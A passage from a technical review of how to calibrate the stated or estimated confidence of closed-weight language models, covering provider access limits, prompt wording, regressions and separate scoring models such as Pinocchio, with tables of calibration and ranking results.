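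Tan and colleagues argue that BaseCal-Proj transfers to new questions better than temperature scaling does. When they trained each method on one of the four trivia datasets and tested it on another, BaseCal-Proj's average ECE hardly changed, while temperature scaling's rose by 0.089. But temperature scaling started from a much lower error. For Llama, adding 0.089 to temperature scaling's average ECE on these datasets gives about 0.15, still below BaseCal-Proj's 0.20. BaseCal is therefore most useful when there are no graded answers, even from a related task.

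The paper does not report AUROC. It shows that, at every confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.95, the answers above the threshold were more accurate with BaseCal-Proj than with the raw score. But a method that only lowered the scores could produce the same result, because fewer answers would pass each threshold. Accepting the same number of answers under both scores would make the comparison fairer.

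A user with some graded answers could also fit Platt scaling to the base model's score, which might remove much of the error on Natural Questions and SQuAD. Both versions of BaseCal require the base model, and BaseCal-Proj also requires the assistant's activations, so neither works for a closed-weight assistant whose provider keeps the base model private.

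## What closed-weight providers let users see and train

The first language model taught to state calibrated confidence was a closed one, GPT-3. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter version through OpenAI's API. They considered reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule more principled, but used supervised fine-tuning, partly because it was easier to do through the API.

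### Teaching GPT-3 with arithmetic

The questions came from 21 kinds of arithmetic task, which Lin and colleagues divided into sub-tasks by number of digits and number format. They measured GPT-3's accuracy on each sub-task and used it as the target confidence for all its answers there. The training set had about 10,000 examples, mostly addition and subtraction. A model trained on these targets can learn which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, but not which questions within a hard group are easy. Lin and colleagues note that "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low target because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong.

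They tested the model on two other groups of questions. One covered multiplication, division and related operations. The other had questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 100. These were much easier for GPT-3, whose median accuracy across sub-tasks was 65%, compared with 21% in training. The calibration error in the table is like the ECE, but each bin has the same number of answers.

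| Score | Several answers: Brier | Calibration error | Multiplication and division: Brier | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, fine-tuned | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Probability of "True", fine-tuned | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Probability of the answer, untrained | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Same score for every answer | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

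Stated confidence scored clearly best of the four on the questions with several answers, but worst on multiplication and division, slightly behind a constant. The paper's claim that it generalized reasonably well to both groups therefore seems generous. The paper also gives a second pair of Brier scores for the tuned model's stated confidence, 0.290 on the questions with several answers and 0.127 on multiplication and division. A logistic regression on the number of digits, the operation and the number format scored 0.297 and 0.177. By those figures, fine-tuning hardly beat a simple rule about difficulty on the questions with several answers.

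With 50 examples of questions, answers and target confidences in its prompt, GPT-3 came close to the fine-tuned model's calibration without any training. This method needed log-probabilities, because the score was an average of the five most probable confidence tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

### What each repair needs

The methods in the earlier sections need different kinds of access:

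| Repair | Access it needs |
|---|---|
| Changing the prompt | Text |
| Regression on stated confidence or sample agreement | Text and grades |
| Regression on P(True) or answer probability | Log-probabilities and grades |
| Fine-tuning on replies that include a confidence | A tuning service, or the weights |
| Reinforcement learning with a scoring rule as reward | The weights, or a service that accepts a custom reward |
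| Probe | Activations and grades |
| ConfTuner's loss, or a penalty for leaving the original model | The weights |

A separate model that reads the question and the answer also needs only text. Closed services do not normally return activations, but some sell embeddings, which are a rough substitute. Lin and colleagues fitted a linear probe to embeddings from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to measure similarity of meaning. The probe's Brier scores were 0.312 on the questions with several answers and 0.140 on multiplication and division, both slightly better than the scores from assigning every answer the same confidence.

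In *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) compared ways of estimating whether a model has clicked on the right part of a screenshot. They could apply 27 methods to four open-weight models, but only eight to the closed models GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Who can still fine-tune a closed model

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organizations that had never run one. On July 2, it also stopped accepting them from organizations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, no customer will be able to start a new job.

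Models that customers have already fine-tuned keep working until OpenAI retires the base model. On January 14, 2027, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their fine-tuned versions. GPT-4.1 mini learned to state its confidence about as well as Llama in the 2025 comparison, but a version tuned in the first days of January will last little more than a week. OpenAI announced these shutdowns three months ahead, although its stated policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models.

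The recommended replacement for GPT-4.1 mini is GPT-6 Luna. Customers can't transfer their tuning to it, and after January 6 they won't be able to tune it through the self-serve platform either. They can keep their training examples, which may be useful with another provider, but they would have to recompute the targets because those describe what GPT-4.1 mini gets right. The shutdown will also probably prevent outside researchers from repeating the 2025 experiment on the same closed model.

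Google still offers supervised fine-tuning, which became generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash on November 20, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. A user could train the model on questions paired with answers and confidences, as the researchers did with GPT-4.1 mini. The entries for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, all from the same month, don't mention fine-tuning.

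Google's fine-tuning service has had gaps too. In a forum post, *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer said their product ran on tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google planned to shut down on June 17, 2026. When the customer posted, Google did not offer fine-tuning for any Gemini 3 model, so they could not move their tuning to a newer model.

Amazon's Bedrock service sells access to models from several companies. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed fine-tuning support for four of Amazon's closed text models (Nova 2 Lite, Nova Lite, Nova Micro and Nova Pro), several open-weight Llama models, and one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku.

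Claude 3 Haiku dates from March 2024 and may no longer be a practical option. Anthropic retired it on its API on April 20, 2026, according to the model directory entry *Claude Haiku 3*. Bedrock sets its own retirement dates, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, so the model can remain available there after that date. But AWS restricts customization of models it classes as "Legacy", and new customers can't adopt them. None of Anthropic's later models was on the list.

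For someone starting in December 2026, the clearest options for fine-tuning a closed model are Gemini 3.8 Flash and Amazon's Nova models. None of the studies described so far tested calibration training on either.

### Which models return log-probabilities

*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) includes a table of log-probability access compiled in September 2026. The version below adds the GPT-6 models, using OpenAI's *Changelog* and its guide *Using GPT-6*.

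| Model | Released | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | August 2024, April 2025 | Yes, up to 20 tokens per position |
| o1, GPT-5 | December 2024, August 2025 | No |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | December 2025, March 2026 | In some settings, up to 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | September 2026 | No |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | September and October 2026 | Only with reasoning off |
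| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Yes, up to 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | November 2025, February 2026 | No |
| All Claude models | | No |

Google quickly changed its position on log-probabilities. It introduced them for Gemini on July 16, 2025, as a way to build more reliable applications (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro apparently returned them for a while, because the forum post *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* describes a working program that began to fail from one day to the next. Another user, J_Kvt, asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*), and was told that the models were working as intended and that Gemini 3 models no longer return log-probabilities.

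Recent GPT models return log-probabilities for some requests but not others. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and got the log-probability of the token the model wrote, but got a server error when requesting two or more alternatives. Another developer later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but not from GPT-5.4 mini.

P(True) compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", but a user who sees only the token the model wrote has just one of them. If the model writes "Yes" with a probability of 0.72, the user doesn't know how much of the remaining 0.28 went to "No". If it writes "No", the user has to guess the probability of "Yes". A regression can't restore the ranking information lost this way.

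Having to turn reasoning off is a more serious restriction, since the user may want the model to reason before it answers. The user could let GPT-6 Luna answer with reasoning on, then show it the answer with reasoning off and read P(True). The score would come from a quick second look at the answer, and whether it ranks answers well would need testing.

Claude and Gemini 3 users can estimate confidence only from what the model states and from agreement among samples. GPT-6 Astra users can still measure agreement by asking the same question many times, but they can't adjust how much the answers vary because the model doesn't accept a custom temperature.

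### When the provider changes the model

A regression describes how one model's scores relate to its accuracy on one kind of question. If either the scores or the accuracy changes, the regression can be wrong. Suppose a model states 90% on a set of questions and gets 70% of them right, so the regression maps 0.9 to 0.7. The provider then improves the model, which now gets 80% right but still states 90%. The corrected score is still 70%, which is 10 percentage points too low, even though the model has become more accurate and better calibrated.

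Providers sometimes change a model without changing its name. OpenAI's "chat-latest" refers to the model currently used in ChatGPT, and OpenAI switched it to a newer model in June, August and October 2026. On September 25, OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna process images. The fix made the models better at visual tasks but left their names the same, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A regression fitted to image questions before that date would also need to be re-evaluated.

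The choice of score may need checking as well as the regression. For each model and dataset, Kumar and colleagues ranked the methods by how well they separated correct clicks on screenshots from incorrect ones. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.705 between pairs of open-weight cases, but only 0.08 between open-weight and closed models, using the eight methods available for both. This is a good reason not to choose a confidence score for a closed model based on tests on open ones, although clicking on screenshots is very different from answering questions.

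A user who keeps a fixed set of questions with known answers can easily check whether an old regression still works after the model changes. The user runs the new model on the set, applies the regression, and compares the average corrected score with the accuracy. With 100 questions and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error of the accuracy is about 4 percentage points, so this would usually reveal a shift of 10 points but not one of 3. The comparison can also miss errors that cancel out, such as overconfidence on some questions and underconfidence on others. Refitting the regression on the new model's answers takes a fraction of a second. Replacing a fine-tuned model takes much more work, because the user has to repeat the training on the new model, if the provider allows it.

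### Closed models with good confidence from a prompt

Restricted access matters less if a model's stated confidence is already good. In July 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues published a test of fifteen closed models, none of which they trained. The 200 private questions cover spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model answered every question three times, giving a probability from 0 to 100 each time.

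Claude Opus 4.6 had a smoothed calibration error of 0.059. This measure replaces the bins of the ECE with a weighted average over answers with similar scores, so it doesn't jump when an answer crosses the edge of a bin. Opus had an ordinary ECE of 0.069, and GPT-5 at its standard setting had 0.067. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.053.

The last column of the table gives the Brier score that each model would get if every answer had a confidence equal to the model's accuracy *a*. This score is *a*(1 − *a*).

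| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5, standard | 0.766 | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

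Opus 4.6 did much better than a constant confidence score would have, so its low calibration error didn't come from giving every answer the same score. Its remaining error was mostly underconfidence, which appeared in all four kinds of question. A regression fitted to an overconfident model would lower Opus's scores and make the underconfidence worse.

The constant is also a fairer comparison than the paper's random-guessing baseline of 0.1875, because random guessing gets a low Brier score partly by being so predictably wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 did slightly worse than that baseline, but its confidence was still more useful than a constant confidence equal to its own accuracy.

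A regression can't do much for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Its stated confidence was mostly either near 25% or above 80%, yet its accuracy barely changed with confidence. An isotonic regression would therefore give almost every answer a score near 0.55. That would remove most of the calibration error and lower the Brier score to about 0.25, but the user would still not know which answers to check. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored no better than a constant, but with an ECE of 0.198 it had a large mapping error that a regression could remove. The algebra of the Brier score implies that this error accounts for at least 0.198², or about 0.04, of its Brier score of 0.213, so a good correction could bring the score clearly below the constant's.

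Flash-Lite might still benefit from another source of confidence, such as agreement among samples, or from separate regressions for each kind of question. Two hundred questions of four unusual kinds are a small basis for judging a model in general, so even Opus 4.6 users should measure the model's calibration on their own tasks.

### Changing the wording of the prompt

A user can also try to get better confidence scores by changing the prompt. Hsiao tested this on models acting as judges, which decide whether a text meets some criterion. The main test had 2,700 cases from nine tasks, in which the model judged whether a source supported a claim or a summary. The basic prompt asked for true or false and a confidence from 0 to 100, and explained what the numbers mean. The longer prompt added a warning that the model had been consistently overconfident in past evaluations, and told the model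 to argue for "true", then for "false", before deciding.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the calibration error fell from 8.9% to 3.8%, or from 9.1% to 3.3% by the figures in the paper's main comparison. It fell for all ten models in that comparison, though not equally:

| Model | Basic prompt | Longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1% | 3.3% |
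| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1% | 11.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the warning. The warning alone lowered the error by an average of 4.5 percentage points on the older models and 3.6 on the newer ones. Arguing both sides without the warning changed the error by at most 0.2 points, although it made the models use more of the scale.

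Unlike a regression, the longer prompt also affected the judgments themselves. Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on true cases and on false ones, fell by 1.8 points on the older models and rose by 0.7 on the newer ones.

The warning probably works much like a regression that lowers the scores, except that the user can't control by how much. The user can apply it without grades, but needs grades to check that the model isn't underconfident, in which case the warning would be the wrong instruction. Hsiao compares the prompt with the basic one and with a method based on log-probabilities, but not with a regression on the basic prompt's confidence. Such a regression might have done as well on all ten models.

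Hsiao's comparison of stated confidence with log-probabilities suggests that losing log-probabilities may matter less than it used to. It covers the four GPT models that returned them, which judged summaries for consistency, coherence and relevance. On criteria where experts often disagree, log-probability scores held up better than stated confidence for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but worse for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The comparison tested how well scores follow human ratings, and it included only four models from one company, so it doesn't settle which source is easier to calibrate.

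Prompts need rechecking after a model change too. Compared with the basic prompt, the same wording cut Sonnet 4.5's error by almost two thirds but Sonnet 4.6's by about a fifth, to 8.1%. Anyone relying on the earlier figure would have expected less than half that error.

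## Using a separate model to score a closed model's answers

If a provider offers neither fine-tuning nor log-probabilities, a user can still train a different model to score the closed model's answers. The user sends the closed model a set of questions with known answers, grades the replies, and fine-tunes an open-weight model to predict the grades. Kapoor and colleagues used the same method to train a model to predict the grades of its own answers, whereas here the answers come from the closed model. The closed model stays unchanged, and scoring a new answer takes no further calls to it.

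The scoring model reads only the question and the answer. It can learn which kinds of question the closed model tends to get wrong and which features of the text go with mistakes, and it can check an answer against information it learned in training. It has no access to the closed model's activations or token probabilities. If the closed model wrote a wrong date that was only slightly more probable than the right one, the text may not show how close the two probabilities were.

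### Llama scoring GPT-4o's answers

Li and colleagues used ConfTuner, which trains stated confidence with the Brier score, to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to score GPT-4o's answers. They compared its scores with the confidence that GPT-4o stated itself:

| Questions | ECE, GPT-4o → Llama | AUROC, GPT-4o → Llama |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.261 → 0.111 | 0.702 → 0.721 |
| GSM8K | 0.053 → 0.050 | 0.528 → 0.541 |
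| TriviaQA | 0.134 → 0.108 | 0.615 → 0.623 |
| StrategyQA | 0.060 → 0.061 | 0.524 → 0.649 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.313 → 0.156 | 0.603 → 0.604 |
| Average | 0.164 → 0.097 | 0.595 → 0.628 |

The average AUROC rose by only 0.033, and about three quarters of that gain came from StrategyQA. The average gain on the other four datasets was 0.010. The ECE fell mainly on HotpotQA and TruthfulQA, where GPT-4o's stated confidence had been worst calibrated. A regression on GPT-4o's stated confidence might have produced similar improvements, but Li and colleagues didn't test one.

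Asking GPT-4o three times for several guesses with confidences and averaging the results gave an AUROC of 0.641, higher than Llama's, and an ECE of 0.150. A user who can make three calls per question could fit a regression to that average and might get better scores than Llama's without training a model.

### Predicting another model's errors

Kapoor and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B to score both their own and each other's answers. Mistral had a higher AUROC on Llama 2's answers than Llama 2 did, even though it lacked Llama 2's internal state. The researchers conclude that what the models learn is probably not specific to the model that produced the answers, so one strong open model could score the answers of many others, including closed ones.

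But Mistral is also the stronger model, so it could have done better even if Llama 2 had private information about its own errors. Xiao and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to distinguish these explanations. When the models were given the answers, Qwen was better at predicting both its own correctness and Llama's. Qwen also scores higher on MMLU (83.5% against 78.3%), which helps it recognize wrong answers. When the models were given only the questions, they were about equally good at predicting each model's correctness. If either had private information about its own ability, it should have predicted its own correctness better than the other model did.

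Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found a small exception in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or those of another model reading the same question. On full test sets of factual questions, the other model's activations predicted correctness about as well as the model's own for two of three models. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of these questions, so a sign that one would succeed usually applied to the other.

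Ashuach and colleagues therefore also tested the probes on questions that only one of the two models got right. On such questions from TriviaQA and HotpotQA, probes on the model's own activations had an AUROC 0.015 to 0.034 higher than the best alternative, but they had no advantage in mathematics. This makes sense if the two models have learned different facts, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on the problem rather than the model.

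The gap may overstate what a model's own activations add. On these questions, the first model fails whenever the other succeeds, so signs that the other will succeed are misleading about the first. The probes also read only the question, so the result doesn't show how much private information remains once a scoring model has seen the answer. Still, a user scoring a closed model probably loses little by lacking its activations. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports a similar result for behavior rather than correctness. Other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behavior better than its own predictions did.

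### Pinocchio

The largest test on closed models is in *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026). The estimator, also called Pinocchio, is Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model that reads text and images, fine-tuned with LoRA. Its prompt contains the question, the answer, and the names of the benchmark and the model that answered. As in the written-question design of Kapoor and colleagues, the prompt ends by asking whether the answer is correct, and the score is the probability the fine-tuned model assigns to "yes".

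The training data has 32,419 graded answers from seven models: Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, Kimi 3, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B. Strong models make few mistakes on many older benchmarks, which would leave the estimator with few wrong answers to learn from. Hayes and colleagues therefore favored benchmarks on which strong models are right 20% to 80% of the time. Eleven of the 20 they chose involve images, which still cause many errors. They kept all answers to the same question on the same side of the train-test split.

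They compared Pinocchio with other scores on 1,953 new answers from GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5:

| Score | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| Stated confidence, Platt scaling | 0.610 | 0.232 | 0.034 |
| Stated confidence, isotonic regression | 0.644 | 0.231 | 0.009 |
| GPT-5 mini as an untrained judge | 0.532 | 0.257 | 0.110 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.107 |

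Isotonic regression on the stated confidence has a far better ECE than Pinocchio. However, about half of the answers were correct, so giving every answer the same score would result in a Brier score of about 0.25, and the regression's 0.231 is only slightly lower. Pinocchio is better at ranking answers by how likely they are to be correct. With a cutoff on its scores at which 90% of accepted answers are right, a user could accept 27% to 35% of answers without review, depending on the model.

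The AUROC for new answers from the four stronger training models was similar, between 0.852 and 0.862. Hayes and colleagues did not compare Pinocchio with those models' stated confidence, which may be a harder baseline. In the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, for example, Claude Opus 4.6's stated confidence was good without any training.

Part of Pinocchio's 0.863 AUROC comes from differences between benchmarks. The prompt names the benchmark each question is from, so Pinocchio can learn that models do worse on one benchmark than another. Removing the benchmark and model names lowered the AUROC to 0.813, which is a better estimate of performance on questions that don't come from a known benchmark.

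Within single benchmarks, the AUROC averaged 0.793 but varied widely. In the error analysis, it ranged from 0.616 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, to 0.995 on LiveBench, which covers mathematics, coding and reasoning. A separate table gives 0.766 and 0.958 for the same two benchmarks, and its lowest value is 0.557, on the version of Humanity's Last Exam with images. Each figure in that table is based on 58 to 125 answers, so the exact values are uncertain, but the variation is too large to ignore. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, the AUROC was 0.653, hardly better than that of stated confidence across all benchmarks.

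Pinocchio's scores reflect the quality of the answer as well as the difficulty of the question. On 397 questions that some of the training models got right and others got wrong, it ranked right answers above wrong ones with an average within-question AUROC of 0.726. A score based on the question alone would get 0.5. Pinocchio can therefore help choose among several models' answers.

### Models that Pinocchio was not trained on

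Hayes and colleagues then tested Pinocchio on thirteen models whose answers were not in its training data. These are the results for the five closed ones:

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.804 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.783 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.807 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.863 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.832 |

The other eight were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Devstral 2 24B, Gemma 2 9B, OLMo 2 7B, Olmo 3.1 32B, Granite 4.1 30B and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.793 to 0.828, and the average over all thirteen was 0.814. The GPT-6 Astra test used 380 answers to held-out questions. The other models answered a fuller set, and if that set includes questions from the training data, their AUROCs may be somewhat inflated. Astra's result is close to the average, so any inflation is probably small.

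Hayes and colleagues also measured agreement among ten answers sampled from Llama-3.1-8B for each of 700 hard questions. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.477, against 0.811 for Pinocchio on the same answers. The model often repeated the same wrong answer, and the software that grouped answers by meaning worked poorly on long ones. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, a closely related measure reached 0.740, so repeated sampling is still worth trying for short factual answers.

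Training Pinocchio took two to three hours on four GPUs, and scoring an answer takes about 0.1 seconds on one GPU. Hayes and colleagues have also released a text-only version with 0.8 billion parameters. Its AUROC was 0.861, about the same as the 8-billion-parameter model's. Someone who trains their own estimator will probably spend more on collecting and grading answers than on computation. In an earlier experiment with fewer source models, training on 2,000 graded answers gave 91% of the performance of the full training set, and 5,000 gave 96%.

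### Fitting a regression to Pinocchio's scores

Pinocchio's probabilities were much less accurate for new models than its ranking was. Hayes and colleagues fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression to 100 graded answers per model and tested them on the rest:

| Model | In training data | Raw ECE | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | 0.106 | 0.067 | 0.076 |
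| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 0.078 | 0.062 | 0.050 |
| Qwen3.5 | Yes | 0.103 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Mistral-7B | No | 0.213 | 0.080 | 0.059 |
| Gemma 2 9B | No | 0.282 | 0.078 | 0.055 |
| OLMo 2 7B | No | 0.296 | 0.066 | 0.052 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | No | 0.251 | 0.081 | 0.062 |

The raw errors for the last four models are large, probably because these models are right less often than the ones in the training data. The regressions removed most of the error. Platt scaling left the ranking unchanged because it applies a strictly increasing function. Isotonic regression created ties, which lowered the AUROC by 0.005 to 0.013 for the first three models. All four new models in this test have open weights, so the test doesn't show how far off the raw probabilities are for a new closed model.

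Pinocchio did worse on new subjects than on new models. Hayes and colleagues trained four versions of it, each without one group of subjects, and tested each version on the omitted group. The ECE was 0.271 over the four tests. Platt scaling on about 100 answers from the omitted subjects lowered it to 0.050, and isotonic regression lowered it to 0.080. But the AUROC was also lower than on new models, and the regressions could not restore it. After either regression, a user would know roughly how often the answers are right but would be less able to tell which ones are right.

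Leaving individual benchmarks out of the training data barely lowered the average AUROC, which was 0.875 on the missing benchmarks and 0.877 on the others. Related benchmarks usually remained, however. One version was trained without MathVerse, for example, but with three other sets of mathematics problems. Pinocchio therefore seems to need training data from the subject, though not from the same set of questions. When a new subject worsens the ranking as well as the calibration, Hayes and colleagues recommend more fine-tuning instead of a regression.

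### Agreement among several models

A scoring model can also take several models' answers to the same question as input. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, so even an answer that looks plausible by itself becomes more doubtful. Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Influences on LLM Calibration*, based their Calib-n method on this idea. They joined the question to each of *n* models' answers and trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to estimate the probability that each answer was correct.

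The tests covered twelve open-weight models and four sets of questions, with at most 2,000 training questions per set. On Natural Questions, with a prompt that asked for a confidence, the average Brier score for the five largest models was 0.421 for stated confidence, 0.231 for a version of BERT that read only one model's answer, and 0.222 for Calib-n. Agreement between models' answers helped much less than training on grades. Both versions still separated right from wrong answers poorly, since giving every answer a score equal to the model's accuracy always results in a Brier score of 0.25 or less.

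Over all the tests, the version that won most often read only one model's answer and used a different loss. If *t* is the probability that BERT gives to the actual grade, the usual log loss is −ln *t*. The focal loss, apart from a constant factor, is

$$-(1-t)^2 \ln t$$

which gives less weight to answers that BERT already scores well. It is not a proper scoring rule. For an answer that is right 90% of the time, the expected focal loss is lowest at a confidence of about 0.69. A small model trained on 2,000 questions tends to be overconfident, so a loss that pulls scores toward 0.5 may have offset one error with another. With more training data, the same loss could make the scores too low.

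The study also reports that adding Platt scaling to Calib-n made calibration worse. For Llama 3.1 70B, the ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.157. A well-fitted Platt curve can nearly reproduce the original scores, so an increase this large suggests a problem with the fit rather than with regression in general.

Calib-n does not require access to weights or log-probabilities, so it should work for closed models, though the study included none. It does require an answer from every model in the group for each new question.

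### Errors that a weaker model may miss

Closed models are often stronger than the open models that would score their answers, and a scoring model that can't answer a question may not recognize a plausible wrong answer to it.

Results so far show that a weaker model can still be useful for scoring a stronger model's answers. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on graded MMLU answers from eight models, including Llama 3 70B. On new answers from Llama, the trained model had an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.584 for Llama's own P(True). Llama had not been trained on grades, however, so the comparison doesn't show that the smaller model is inherently better at scoring answers. On answers from Qwen3-32B, which was not among the eight, the small model had an AUROC of 0.877, only slightly above the 0.861 of Qwen3-32B's own untrained P(True).

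Pinocchio's AUROC was at least as high for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 (0.852 for both) as for Llama-3.1-8B (0.825). The estimator's size also made little difference. An estimator with 0.8 billion parameters is unlikely to solve many of these questions, so it probably relies on the type of question and on features of the answer's text. These features include more than hedging, since adding or removing phrases such as "I think" changed the AUROC by less than 0.02.

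Those features may not be the same for every kind of model. When Hayes and colleagues trained only on the four strongest models, the average AUROC on eleven other models was 0.649. Adding answers from GPT-5 mini raised it to 0.778, and adding GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 raised it to 0.814. The gains were greatest for weaker models, so they aren't direct evidence about stronger ones, but they suggest that an estimator can fail on models unlike those it learned from. The most relevant evidence that Pinocchio still works on a newer, stronger model is its AUROC of 0.804 on answers from GPT-6 Astra, which came out after the training.

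The answers that Pinocchio misjudged support the objection better. On benchmarks where the models were right at least 65% of the time, its AUROC was 0.724, compared with 0.909 on those of medium difficulty. The few mistakes a model makes on questions it mostly answers correctly seem harder to detect. On GPQA and on chemistry, legal and financial questions, 17% to 22% of wrong answers got a score above 0.8. Most of these questions require specialist knowledge that a small model probably lacks. ConfTuner's tiny AUROC gain on TruthfulQA also fits the objection, because Llama may share the misconceptions that GPT-4o repeats.

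A weaker model can also score correct answers too low. On the two versions of Humanity's Last Exam, correct answers were rare, and 50% to 63% of them got a score below 0.2. These low scores lead to unnecessary reviews, while a high score for a wrong answer means the mistake goes unreviewed.

A more direct test would be to have the scoring model answer the same questions, then measure the AUROC separately on the questions it gets right and the ones it gets wrong. None of these studies reports that comparison, but a user who has already graded a closed model's answers could make it with little extra work, because they can grade the scoring model with the same answer key.
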